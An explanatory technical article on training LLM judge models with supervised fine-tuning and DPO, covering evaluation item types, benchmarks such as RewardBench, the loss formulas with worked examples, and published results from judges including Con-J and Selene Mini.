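# Training judge models with supervised fine-tuning and DPO: the order and mix of evaluation data

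## What judge models do and what their training data look like

A judge model, also called an evaluator, is a language model that evaluates answers written by other models or by people. It takes a question, one or more answers, and an instruction about what to look for. It then gives a verdict, usually after writing a rationale, the reasoning that leads to the verdict. Developers use judges to compare models, to supply the reward signal for reinforcement learning, and to choose among candidate answers before a user sees any of them.

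Formulas and people used to do this work. Formulas such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words that an answer shares with a reference answer. *From Generation to Judgment*, a survey of the field (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), notes that these formulas perform poorly on open-ended tasks. An answer can be right but use entirely different words from the reference. Human readers recognize this easily, but they are slow and expensive, and developers need new verdicts each time they change a model.

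### Why some groups train a judge

The quickest way to get a judge is to write a prompt for a general-purpose model. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025), the technical report on an 8-billion-parameter judge, notes that prompted judges often agree poorly with people and tend to favour longer answers, answers in a particular position and their own answers. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, write that groups often prefer a trained judge because it can match a larger prompted model and is less prone to the common biases.

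Another reason is that a general model may apply the wrong standard. Its earlier training determines how much unsupported detail it accepts before calling an answer a hallucination, and Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026) argue in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* that this threshold rarely matches the one a particular deployment needs. In their setting, a judge checks each step taken by an agent, a model that works through a task in steps. At that frequency, a small local model is clearly cheaper and faster than calls to a remote frontier model.

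They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, separately on six yes/no criteria such as hallucination and safety leakage. Averaged over the six, the trained judge scored 90.4 on macro-F1 (a measure explained below), compared with 74.5 for the starting model and 78.6 for Gemini 3.6 Flash, the best prompted frontier model. The comparison favours the trained judge because its test items come from the same datasets as its training items. It had seen many examples labelled by the same standards, while the frontier models had only a prompt. Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT 5.6 both beat it on one criterion, whether an agent filled in a tool's parameters correctly. The result is still relevant to a company with its own standard and labelled examples, because such a company's situation is much like this experiment's.

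### One question, three kinds of item

Suppose the question is "Why does the Moon have phases?" Answer A is "The Sun always lights half of the Moon, and as the Moon circles the Earth we see more or less of the lit half." Answer B is "The Earth's shadow covers part of the Moon, and the covered part changes during the month." Answer A is right, and Answer B mistakenly describes a lunar eclipse. This question and its two answers can become three different training items.

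| Item | What the prompt contains | What the judge should output |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | The question, answer B, and a scale from 1 to 5 for accuracy | A rationale, then "2" |
| Comparison | The question, answers A and B, and the instruction to pick the more accurate one | A rationale, then "A" |
| Yes/no classification | The question, answer B, and "Does the answer give the correct cause?" | A rationale, then "No" |

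Many papers call ratings "pointwise" evaluation and comparisons "pairwise" evaluation. The classification item has only one answer in its prompt, so it is a rating with labels instead of numbers. The term "rating item" below includes classification items unless the difference matters.

A comparison yields a winner even when both answers are bad, so it doesn't show whether the winner is good. A rating can show this, but only if the judge applies the scale consistently across questions. Sources differ somewhat on which form matters more in practice. Singh and colleagues call comparison the dominant way of deploying judges. Based on more than 100 user interviews, *Atla Selene Mini* reports that users prefer scores, because a score can express how severe a fault is, and that comparison data are uncommon in industrial use.

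Comparing answers in pairs also takes more computation than rating them individually when there are many to sort. Rating eight answers takes eight calls to the judge, while comparing every pair takes 28. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that training a model against a comparison judge took roughly six times as long as training against a rating judge on the same hardware.

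Training sets often mix the forms in unequal amounts. The base data in *OffsetBias* (2024), a project on reducing judge bias, began as 199,900 ratings and 68,700 comparisons. The team then converted 3,100 of the ratings into comparisons to narrow the gap. This works when two answers to the same question have different scores, because the higher-scoring answer is the winner. Converting comparisons into ratings is harder, because knowing that A beat B does not determine a score for either.

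### Two things called "pairwise data"

Descriptions of direct preference optimisation (DPO) also use the word "pairwise", but there it refers to a pair of outputs, not to the two answers in a comparison item's prompt. DPO needs two judgments of the same item, one preferred and one rejected, and the item can be of any kind.

The rating item in the table contains only answer B, but two judgments of that answer can form a pair for DPO. The preferred judgment might explain that the answer confuses phases with eclipses and give it a 2, while the rejected one might praise the answer for a clear and correct mechanism and give it a 4. It is just as common for a comparison item to have only a single good judgment, which can be used for supervised fine-tuning because that requires no preference between judgments.

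*Beyond Scalar Reward Model* (2024), which introduced a judge named Con-J, uses notation that distinguishes pairs of answers from pairs of judgments. Each of its training examples has five parts: a question, a better and a worse answer, and a better and a worse judgment. The answers are part of the prompt, and the model learns to produce the better judgment and avoid the worse one. Con-J uses both kinds of pair at once, which may be part of why readers confuse them.

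The most direct way to make judgment pairs is to sample many judgments from a stronger "teacher" model and sort them by whether the verdict matches the known label. *J4R* (2025) describes baselines built this way, with 20 judgments sampled per item from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and each pair made of one correct and one incorrect judgment. Singh and colleagues did the same with GPT-4o, keeping only the items for which it had produced at least one correct and one incorrect judgment. Because the teacher must judge the same item both correctly and incorrectly to produce a pair, very easy and very hard items drop out unless the team finds another use for them.

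*Atla Selene Mini* instead fixes the verdicts first, then prompts a model to argue for each one. For a comparison or a yes/no item, the rejected verdict is the opposite of the true one. For a rating on a scale of 1 to 5, it is a randomly drawn score at least two points off, such as 4 or 5 when the true score is 2. The rationale did not match the verdict in 23.7% of the rejected judgments, compared with 0.8% of the preferred ones. *FairJudge* (2026) pairs a judgment from a stronger teacher with one from the current judge, or a weaker one, on the same input.

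"Comparison data before DPO" and "DPO data" therefore refer to different choices. A team that adds comparison items to its supervised stage is choosing which item types to train on. This is not yet preference training, and the later DPO stage could use ratings alone.

### Stages, order and item types

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the judge to reproduce a given good judgment. DPO trains the judge to make the preferred judgment of a pair more probable relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen reference model. Studies compare four arrangements of the two:

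- SFT only, on good judgments.
- DPO only, on judgment pairs, starting from a model that already follows instructions.
- SFT then DPO, as two separate stages.
- A combined loss, in which a single stage adds the SFT loss on the preferred judgment to the DPO loss.

According to Li and colleagues, SFT is the most widely used of these methods. Judges trained with DPO often add an SFT loss to the DPO loss. Con-J, Selene Mini and the DPO baseline in *J4R* all do this. Con-J gives the SFT loss a small weight, while Selene Mini weights the two losses equally.

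Published descriptions do not always distinguish the last two arrangements. In *Direct Judgement Preference Optimization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained the SFR-Judge family of judges on 680,000 examples. Zangooei and colleagues describe the recipe as SFT followed by DPO. Singh and colleagues list it under the combined loss, which is probably the safer description because three of them also worked on SFR-Judge. The difference affects any count of the studies that support each arrangement.

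A team chooses which training stages to use, what order to run them in, and what kinds of item to put in each. These are separate choices, but an experiment can easily change two of them together. If one judge gets SFT on ratings and another gets the same SFT and then DPO on comparisons, the second has had both an extra stage and a new item type, so we can't tell from its score which of them helped. A clean test changes the training method and keeps the items fixed, as Singh and colleagues did when they trained SFT, DPO and combined-loss judges on the same inputs.

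Many newer judges follow SFT with reinforcement learning that rewards correct verdicts, instead of DPO. *RightDiff* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), for example, used 50,000 examples for SFT and then 5,000 comparison items for reinforcement learning. Its reward also depends on whether the judge identified the differences that mattered.

### How to score a judge

The basic measure of a judge is agreement with human labels, which is the share of items on which its verdict matches the human one. For comparisons and classifications, papers usually call this accuracy. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) notes that accuracy on several older preference datasets reaches at most 60 to 70%, because the annotators disagreed with one another. Some newer test sets avoid this problem by using questions with checkable answers, so the judge's verdict is compared with the correct answer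 instead of a person's preference.

Accuracy is misleading when one label is much more common than the other. If the correct label is "yes" for 90 of 100 answers, a judge that always outputs "yes" is 90% accurate but useless. Macro-F1 gives both labels equal weight by averaging their F1 scores. A label's F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), where precision is the share of the judge's uses of the label that are correct, and recall is the share of the label's true cases that the judge finds. The always-yes judge has an F1 of about 0.95 for "yes" and 0 for "no", so its macro-F1 is about 0.47.

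The usual measure for numerical ratings is Pearson correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how linearly the judge's scores rise and fall with the human scores. It is unaffected by a constant offset, so a judge that always scores exactly one point too high has a correlation of 1 even though it never matches the human score. Such an offset is harmless when the scores are used to rank answers, but serious when they are compared with a fixed cut-off.

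Position consistency measures how often a judge comparing two answers picks the same one after they swap places. Nandakishore (2026), in *CLM-as-a-Judge*, found that Qwen3-8B, prompted as a judge, changed its decision on 21.9% of items when the order changed. A consistent judge can still be inaccurate. In the same experiment, a model that selects the answer whose numerical representation is most similar to the question's changed its decision on only 0.02% of items, but its accuracy on the two-answer tests was between 47.5 and 59.3%, where guessing gives 50%. Singh and colleagues therefore report "consistent accuracy", a version of accuracy that accounts for order effects.

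### RewardBench and its successors

RewardBench, released in 2024 by Lambert and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI, is the most common test in this literature. They designed it for reward models, which supply the training signal in reinforcement learning, and judge developers soon adopted it. Each item is a prompt with a better and a worse answer, so random guessing scores 50%. The four core sections hold 2,985 items: 358 in ordinary chat, 456 in hard chat with trick questions and subtle differences, 740 in safety, and 1,431 in reasoning, where many items pair working code with buggy code. A fifth section drew on older preference datasets and had half weight in the original overall score.

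RewardBench has since become too easy for the best models. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) describes scores as close to saturation and adds that the test's construction favours models trained on preference data from GPT-4. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a harder successor from largely the same team, has 1,865 items in six domains, mostly with prompts from real users that had not appeared in earlier tests. Most items offer one correct answer among four, so guessing scores 25% on them. Models score about 20 points lower on average than on the original.

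Two other frequently used tests are RM-Bench and JudgeBench. RM-Bench checks whether a judge detects small differences in content when length and formatting favor the worse answer. JudgeBench consists of 620 pairs of responses to difficult questions with objectively correct answers. Nandakishore's results from October 2026 cover all four tests. Accuracy is in %, and the RewardBench 2 column leaves out one of its six domains, in which several answers are equally correct.

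| | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50 | 25 | 50 | 50 |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 77.8 | 67.5 | 67.6 | 61.1 |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 86.8 | 73.2 | 72.6 | 61.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-8B, a reward model | 97.6 | 87.6 | 92.3 | 76.4 |

The set-up capped output at 64 tokens, too few for a proper rationale, so both Qwen models could probably do better. The choice of test still clearly matters, since moving from the 8-billion-parameter model to the 32-billion-parameter one gains nine points on RewardBench but less than half a point on JudgeBench.

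Newer tests had only partly replaced RewardBench by late 2026. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench 2* entry in a benchmark database lists the successor as not yet saturated, and *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), from September, uses it together with JudgeBench, RM-Bench and RMB. But in November, Chen and colleagues still reported results on the original alongside RM-Bench. The number of specialised tests has also grown. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) covers law, and *Multimodal RewardBench 2* covers images mixed with text, where GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 66–75%, compared with more than 90% for people.

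The original RewardBench is often the only test that several papers on judges from 2024 and early 2025 have in common, so it is hard to avoid when comparing them. All its items are comparisons, so a higher score is not evidence that a judge has become better at rating. Wang and colleagues addressed this by testing SFR-Judge on 13 benchmarks, of which seven use comparisons, four use ratings and two use classification.

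## What supervised fine-tuning teaches a judge

The training step in supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is standard. Most of the choices that shape the judge are about which judgments it learns to copy, and the team makes these choices before training starts.

### Choosing the judgments to copy

A team first needs items with known verdicts. Public datasets contain many, because people have already scored the answers or picked the better of two. These datasets rarely include rationales, which Wang and colleagues note are expensive for people to write. A verdict is only correct relative to some standard, so the judge's prompt has to contain the standard the annotators used. Wang and colleagues wrote a rubric for each dataset and kept the annotators' original instructions where they could find them.

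A stronger teacher model usually writes the missing rationales, without seeing the known verdict. The team samples and sorts the teacher's judgments as it would to make pairs for DPO, but SFT uses only the correct ones. If the known score for the rating item about the Moon is 2, and 13 of the teacher's 20 judgments end in a 2, only those 13 can serve as targets for SFT.

The model can also write its own rationales. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) does this for a safety classifier, which labels a user's prompt as safe or unsafe. Before it was fine-tuned, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote an argument that each prompt was harmless, then an argument that it was harmful, and then weighed the two. This costs less than using a large teacher and avoids copying the teacher's biases, but the model has less to learn from rationales it could already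 write.

Matching the known verdict is only a weak check on a rationale. A comparison item has two possible verdicts, so a teacher that guesses will pass half the time, whatever reasons it gives. *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* (2025), the paper on RISE-Judge, uses a stricter filter, keeping a GPT-4o judgment for SFT only if it matches the known verdict and GPT-4o prefers the same answer after the two are swapped. A teacher that always picks the first answer would fail every time. Judgments that fail go to a later DPO stage, for which SFT is a warm-up.

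Neither filter examines the rationale. *Atla Selene Mini* added a prompted model to remove preferred judgments whose rationale and verdict disagreed. In the finished judge, the two disagreed in only about 0.1% of some 3,000 test judgments. But a rationale can agree with a correct verdict and still contain false statements. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 check the individual statements in their judges' rationales, the 70-billion-parameter judge scored 93.1 out of 100 for factual precision and the 8-billion-parameter judge scored 83.0.

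Filtering also leaves no training target for items that the teacher always gets wrong. For its SFT and DPO baselines, *J4R* kept these items, and those on which all 20 judgments were right, by training on the known verdict without a rationale.

### The loss

Let x be the prompt, which contains the instructions, the question and the answer or answers. Let y₁ to yₙ be the n tokens (words or parts of words) of the target judgment, first the rationale and then the verdict. The usual SFT loss is

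SFT loss = −(1/n) × [log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)]

Each p is the probability that the model gives to the next target token, given the prompt and the target tokens before it. A token with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one with a probability of 0.99 adds 0.01. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss, which makes the target judgment more probable. Wang and colleagues divide by the combined length of the prompt and the judgment instead of by n, so items with long prompts count for less.

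During training, the model always continues from the target's earlier tokens, even where it would have written something else. It therefore learns to give a verdict after a good rationale, but in use the verdict has to follow the model's own rationale, which may be worse.

### How a long rationale dilutes the verdict

When a 150-token judgment contains a one-token verdict, that token supplies one of the 150 terms in the average loss. Wang and colleagues argue that only a few tokens in a judgment determine the outcome, while the rest make the text coherent, so a long rationale can dilute the training signal.

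Wang and colleagues added training items whose prompt asks for a verdict without a rationale. These made up 15% of their data, and *Atla Selene Mini* reports using 30%. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter judge without these items, its average accuracy fell from 80.9% to 76.3% on comparisons and from 85.4% to 84.3% on classification, while its correlation on ratings stayed at 0.68. The judges wrote rationales during these tests, so training on items without rationales helped even when the judges wrote them. Both versions were trained with the combined SFT and DPO loss, so the effect under SFT alone could differ.

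Islam and colleagues tested the problem in SFT itself. They trained a model on each of three safety datasets and tested each model on all three, which gave nine results. With the standard loss, adding a simple rationale before the label lowered the F1 score for unsafe prompts in all nine, by 0.2 to 28.6 points. They then averaged the loss separately over each part of the output, such as the rationale, the label and the formatting, and added these averages with chosen weights, so that the label's share of the loss no longer depended on the length of the rationale. This improved eight of the nine results for models trained with a simple rationale, and seven were then higher than the scores of models trained without one.

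Length may not be the only cause. The model wrote its rationales without seeing the correct label, but each training target ended with that label. If a rationale reached the wrong conclusion, the target paired it with a verdict it did not support. A model trained on such examples would learn to rely less on its own rationale.

There is also some evidence that a judge learns little from the verdict token during SFT when a clear rationale precedes it. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) measured the probability of the verdict in 279 responses from a prompted judge that reasoned first. The median was 1.000 and the lowest was 0.99998, so the rationale had in effect already determined the verdict. A token with that probability adds almost nothing to the SFT loss, so increasing its weight would change little.

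If that also holds for SFT targets, the useful signal is mostly in the rationale, at the points where the judgment could have gone another way. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, looked for those points in 102 judgments by a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They used self-distillation, in which a judge learns from a copy of itself that has also read an annotator's reason for the verdict. Tokens that named and defined the evaluation criteria made up 16.7% of the text but 44.4% of the training loss. In the Moon example, these would be the words where the judge chooses to assess accuracy or clarity.

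This loss differed from SFT's, but the signal in SFT is uneven too. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) found that, in SFT on long reasoning texts, a small share of high-loss tokens provided most of the training signal. Many were words that mark a turn in an argument, such as "Perhaps" and "Thus". Token counts therefore overstate how much the routine parts of a rationale affect training. Items without a rationale probably help for a related reason, since the model has to get from the answers to the verdict without any text in between that gives it away.

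### What the loss leaves out

SFT trains the judge only on good judgments, and its loss has no term for bad ones. In the Moon example, the seven judgments that missed the known score are left out of the training data, so the judge never learns that it is a mistake to praise answer B for its clear mechanism and give it a 4.

SFT discourages some mistakes indirectly, because raising the probability of one token lowers the combined probability of the alternatives at that position. But once a judgment contains a mistake, the judge has to continue from text it wasn't trained on for that item. Bad judgments also share most of their format and vocabulary with good ones, so training on good judgments can make bad ones more probable too.

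The loss also doesn't depend on the size of an error. If the known score is 2, only the probability of "2" enters the loss. If two judges give "2" the same probability, but one puts the rest on 3 and the other puts it on 5, they have the same loss, although the first would be far more useful.

### Atla's experiments in October 2024

Atla, the company that later released Selene Mini, ran an early test of SFT alone. *Selecting a training objective for an AI evaluator* (Andrei, 2024) reported two experiments. Atla sold evaluators, so it had a commercial interest in the subject, though the first result was unfavourable to its own model.

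In that experiment, Atla trained a 70-billion-parameter judge with SFT and compared it with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The trained judge improved on data similar to its training set but got worse on unfamiliar data, and it scored below the Llama model overall. In a blind side-by-side comparison of the two models' critiques, Atla preferred the trained judge's in only one of six cases. The trained judge's critiques closely resembled its training data, which Andrei took as a sign of overfitting.

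The second experiment followed the example of Wang and colleagues, who had first posted their paper a month earlier. Atla trained three judges from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one with SFT, one with DPO and one with a combined loss. Their mean Pearson correlations with the reference scores were 0.43, 0.43 and 0.49, respectively. On BiGGen-Bench, a rating test unlike the training data, the combined-loss judge did slightly worse than the starting model, and the SFT judge did worse still.

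Andrei summed up the results by saying that the combined loss beat DPO and that DPO beat SFT. The correlations support only the first claim, since SFT and DPO tied. Even that claim is based on one average per method with no margin of error, so I would treat it as suggestive.

During training, SFT raised the likelihood of both accurate and inaccurate judgments, while the combined loss raised the likelihood of accurate judgments and lowered that of inaccurate ones. The SFT result would be expected, since its loss has no term for inaccurate judgments. It does not mean that SFT made the judge worse at telling the two apart, because that depends on which likelihood rose more.

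### What Selene Mini used

Atla called its combined loss RPO, for "relative preference optimization". Several methods go by that abbreviation, and the description in the 2024 post, which mentions learning from related but different prompts, does not match a simple sum of SFT and DPO. The January 2025 report on Selene Mini gives an exact formula:

combined loss = DPO loss + α × SFT loss on the preferred judgment

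Atla tried α at 0.5 and 1 and chose the equal weighting, α = 1. It trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for one pass through 577,000 examples from 16 public datasets, which took 16 hours on eight H100 chips.

*Atla Selene Mini* compares the result with the starting model on 11 tests that were not part of the training data. Averaged by type of task, the scores were:

| Task | Starting model | Selene Mini |
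|---|---|---|
| Ratings, three tests (Pearson correlation) | 0.468 | 0.648 |
| Comparisons, six tests (accuracy) | 0.688 | 0.775 |
| Classification, two tests (accuracy) | 0.825 | 0.847 |
| Average of the three | 0.660 | 0.756 |

Selene Mini scored higher on 10 of the 11 tests. On the other, LFQA, which compares long answers to questions, its accuracy fell from 0.730 to 0.688. Atla's earlier SFT judge had scored below its starting model on aggregate. Selene Mini used a different training loss, but it was also a smaller model trained on newly filtered data, and the report includes no version trained on the same data with SFT alone.

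Wang and colleagues trained an SFT-only version of their 8-billion-parameter judge. Compared with the starting model, average accuracy rose from 71.3 to 73.2% on comparisons and from 82.4 to 82.8% on classification, and the correlation on ratings rose from 0.55 to 0.66. SFT alone can therefore improve a judge. Here it helped most with ratings, possibly because a numerical scale has conventions that a model can learn by copying, such as how severe a fault has to be for a score of 2.

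### Where SFT helps least

In *JudgeLRM*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked whether SFT helps less when a judgment takes more reasoning. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on comparisons labelled by GPT-4 and tested it on PandaLM, whose comparisons were labelled by people. They divided the test into five domains and scored each item from 1 to 10 for the reasoning needed to judge it, counting scores of 5 or more as requiring reasoning.

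| Domain | Items requiring reasoning | F1 before SFT | F1 after SFT | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office software | 6.7% | 59.7 | 74.9 | 15.2 |
| Social and professional networking | 11.5% | 50.1 | 58.4 | 8.4 |
| Search and information | 18.5% | 44.1 | 58.1 | 14.1 |
| Everyday tools | 24.2% | 57.2 | 60.8 | 3.6 |
| Entertainment and media | 28.7% | 57.0 | 62.5 | 5.6 |

SFT improved the judge in every domain, but the gains tended to shrink as the share of reasoning items grew. In a straight-line fit, that share accounts for about half the variation in the gains (R² = 0.53). With only five domains, unrelated numbers would fit a line at least this closely about one time in six.

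The team also trained a judge with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct scores. This judge's advantage over the SFT judge grew steadily with the share of reasoning items, from zero in office software to 4.5 points in entertainment and media.

But the two judges also differed in when they gave their explanations. In the paper's example, the SFT judge compares two sets of study notes on American history, one vague and repetitive and the other a list of dated events. It gives both a 5 before criticizing the repetition. The other judge reasons first and scores them 2 and 9, in line with the human preference for the list. Since an explanation written after the scores can't improve them, the experiment shows a weakness of SFT on targets that put the verdict first. SFT on rationales that lead up to the verdict might do better.

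In *MENLO*, Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025) went further and trained with SFT on grades alone, without explanations. Their judges read two answers to the same prompt and grade each from 1 to 5 for how native-like it is, across 47 language varieties. The reinforcement learning runs, in contrast, encouraged the judge to reason before grading. The scores below are macro-F1 over the five grades.

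| Starting model | Before training | SFT on grades alone | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 35.5 | 33.4 | 39.4 |
| Llama4-Scout | 36.1 | 44.2 | 45.6 |

SFT on bare grades made Qwen3-4B, which normally reasons before it answers, a worse judge. Llama4-Scout, which does not normally reason first, gained eight points from the same training, most of what reinforcement learning achieved. Whitehouse and colleagues attribute the difference to whether the model normally reasons first, which seems likely, although the two models also differ in size and architecture. The result is compatible with the benefit that Wang and colleagues found from verdict-only items, because those items were a minority in a mix of mostly rationales, whereas Whitehouse and colleagues used only bare grades.

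The damage also carried over into later training. When Whitehouse and colleagues started reinforcement learning from the SFT judge, the results were little or no better than when they started from the original model. Judges trained on grades alone tended to copy the prompt's placeholder for reasoning instead of writing their own. One way to avoid this is to include reasoning in the first stage, as *Think-J* (2025) did with a small curated set before reinforcement learning.

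## How DPO trains a judge on pairs of judgments

Unlike the SFT loss, DPO uses a bad judgment alongside a good one. In the Moon example, these are the judgments that give answer B a 4 and a 2. The DPO loss depends on how much training has changed the probability of each judgment.

### The loss

Let x be the prompt, j⁺ the preferred judgment and j⁻ the rejected one, each including its rationale and verdict. The log-ratio of a judgment j compares the model in training with the reference model, a frozen copy from before DPO:

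log-ratio(j) = log [p(j | x) / p_ref(j | x)]

Here p(j | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the whole judgment, which is the product of its token probabilities. The reference model's probability for the same text is p_ref(j | x), and the logarithm is natural. The loss for one pair is

margin = β × [log-ratio(j⁺) − log-ratio(j⁻)]

DPO loss = −log σ(margin)

The function σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ) turns the margin into a number between 0 and 1. The team chooses β, a positive constant. With a smaller β, the two log-ratios have to move further apart to reach the same loss.

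*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) derives this formula from reinforcement learning. Suppose each judgment has a reward r(x, j), and training seeks a high reward but pays a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the reference model. The best possible model then satisfies

p(j | x) = p_ref(j | x) × exp(r(x, j) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives r(x, j) = β × log-ratio(j) + β × log Z(x). The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of preferences, takes the probability that j⁺ beats j⁻ to be σ(r(x, j⁺) − r(x, j⁻)). Z(x) is the same for both judgments, so it cancels and leaves σ(margin).

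For this reason, papers often call β × log-ratio(j) the "reward" of a judgment, even though DPO trains no separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method, emphasises that it replaces reinforcement learning with a simple cross-entropy loss.

### A worked example

*Think-J* uses β = 0.1. With that value, three states of a judge have the following losses:

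| State of the judge | Log-ratio of preferred judgment | Log-ratio of rejected judgment | Margin | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Judge P | +2 | −1 | 0.3 | 0.554 |
| Judge Q | −1 | −4 | 0.3 | 0.554 |

At the start, the model in training is identical to the reference model, so both log-ratios are zero. After training, Judge P is 7.4 times as likely as before to produce the preferred judgment and 37% as likely to produce the rejected one, which is what the team wanted.

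In judge Q, the preferred judgment has fallen to 37% of its earlier probability and the rejected one to about 2%. The loss is the same because it depends only on the difference between the log-ratios, which is 3 in both cases.

### Why many recipes add an SFT term

Outcomes like judge Q's are common. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls this "likelihood displacement" and reproduces it with a single training prompt and one-token answers such as "Yes" and "No". After three models had one pass of SFT on the preferred tokens, DPO lowered the preferred token's probability by 0.21 to 0.96 in every run. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the average log-likelihood of full-length responses, both preferred and rejected, also fell on test data.

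Part of the explanation is that the logarithm's curve gives the rejected output a disproportionate effect on the loss, as *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out. Lowering a probability from 0.2 to 0.1 changes its logarithm by 0.69, while raising it from 0.2 to 0.3 changes it by only 0.41. Lowering the rejected output's probability is therefore the easier way to reduce the loss.

According to *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), the lost probability can move to other outputs that were already probable before DPO, so biases from the SFT stage can resurface. In the Moon example, the probability lost by the 2 and the 4 could move to a 3, a 5 or a judgment with no verdict. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) is one of the more recent attempts to design a loss without this problem.

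Displacement does not always harm a judge. A correct judgment can have many wordings, and the judge's accuracy depends on the total probability of all the wordings that end in the right verdict. If probability moves from one of these to another, the judge is no less accurate.

Adding an SFT term breaks the tie between the two judges in the example. The preferred judgment's log-probability is 3 lower under judge Q than under judge P, so Q's SFT loss is higher by 3 in total, or by 0.02 per token for a 150-token judgment. The combined loss is therefore lower for judge P. *Think-J* trained judges with and without the SFT term. Without it, the RewardBench score fell from 83.2 to 81.2 for the judge trained from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and from 83.3 to 82.5 for the one trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

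### Where the pairs come from

DPO can lower its loss by using any feature that separates preferred judgments from rejected ones, even one unrelated to correctness. If the preferred judgments are longer or come from a more polished writer, the judge may learn to imitate that style. What the judge learns therefore depends on the source of the pairs as well as the loss.

One way to build the pairs is to sample a teacher model repeatedly on the same prompt and pair a judgment that reaches the correct verdict with one that doesn't, as the *J4R* baselines do. Both judgments come from the same model, so they should differ little in style. But the errors are the teacher's, and a 70-billion-parameter teacher may rarely make the mistakes typical of an 8-billion-parameter judge. In the mathematical analysis of *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025),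 DPO gets no signal about an output that never appears in the pairs.

In *Self-rationalization improves LLM as a fine-grained judge*, Trivedi, Gulati and colleagues (2024) sample the judgments from the judge they are training, after SFT, so the rejected ones are mistakes it actually makes. As with a teacher, items the judge always gets wrong yield no pairs, although they may be the ones it most needs training on.

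Hints can produce a pair of judgments from nearly every comparison item. The model writes one rationale after a correct hint about which answer is better and another after an incorrect hint. *Learning LLM-as-a-Judge for Preference Alignment* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this method for Con-J. Because the hint supplies the verdict, a rationale can sound convincing without containing the steps that would lead a judge to that verdict.

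**Writing a rationale for each possible verdict** extends hints to ratings, where more than one wrong verdict is possible. *Atla Selene Mini* generates these rationales by prompting, and its rejected judgments were self-contradictory far more often than its preferred ones. A judge could lower its loss on those pairs by avoiding contradictions, without getting any better at evaluating answers.

*Think-J* trains a second model, a "critic", to write a rationale for a given verdict. After the judge evaluates an item, the critic writes a judgment for the opposite verdict. The critic's judgment is the rejected one in the pair if the judge was right and the preferred one if the judge was wrong. Every item therefore yields a pair. But if the judge is right on 80% of items, the critic's text is the rejected one in 80% of pairs, and the judge could learn to avoid the critic's style. *Think-J* limits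 the difference in style by training both models on the same 707 examples.

Some teams mix several kinds of pair. Wang and colleagues used three, each aimed at a different aspect of evaluation. A team could check for style differences between preferred and rejected judgments by training a classifier to tell them apart without seeing the items being judged. If the classifier succeeds, the judge could also learn to tell them apart without evaluating the items.

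### Con-J: SFT and DPO on the judge's own judgments

In *Learning LLM-as-a-Judge for Preference Alignment*, the conference version of the Con-J paper, Ye and colleagues trained separate judges from Qwen2-7B-Instruct on three commercial datasets: about 120,000 comparisons of creative writing, 50,000 of mathematics and 50,000 of code. One person labelled each comparison and another verified the label.

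For each comparison, the starting model wrote eight judgments without a hint. These supplied up to four pairs, and the two hints supplied another. Judgments with no clear verdict, including those cut off at 512 tokens, counted as rejected. When Ye and colleagues left these judgments out, the judge's outputs kept growing longer during training.

Ye and colleagues trained Con-J with the combined loss and gave the SFT part a weight of 0.000001. They kept it this small because every preferred judgment followed the same template, and a larger weight quickly raised the template's probability. The table shows accuracy in %.

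| Judge | Creative writing | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct, untrained | 53.6 | 63.4 | 61.7 |
| SFT only | 54.6 | 64.2 | 63.5 |
| DPO only | 72.2 | 81.3 | 70.3 |
| Con-J without hints | 61.3 | 77.4 | 68.2 |
| Con-J | 72.4 | 85.0 | 70.1 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 55.6 | 74.8 | 68.1 |

SFT on the correct judgments added between 0.8 and 1.8 points, while the full method added between 8.4 and 21.6. Ye and colleagues explain the gap with an example. "Answer 1 has logical errors, so answer 2 is better" can be a correct judgment for one item, and the same sentence with the numbers reversed can be correct for another. Under SFT, the model can lower its loss by learning the shared wording. Under DPO, it has to learn when each version is right, because the wording doesn't distinguish the preferred judgment from the rejected one.

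The comparison puts SFT at a disadvantage, however, because the model had written the training judgments itself and could already produce their format and most of their reasoning. The model would have had more to learn from SFT on a stronger teacher's judgments. The result shows that the rejected judgments were very useful in this setting, but not that SFT always adds so little.

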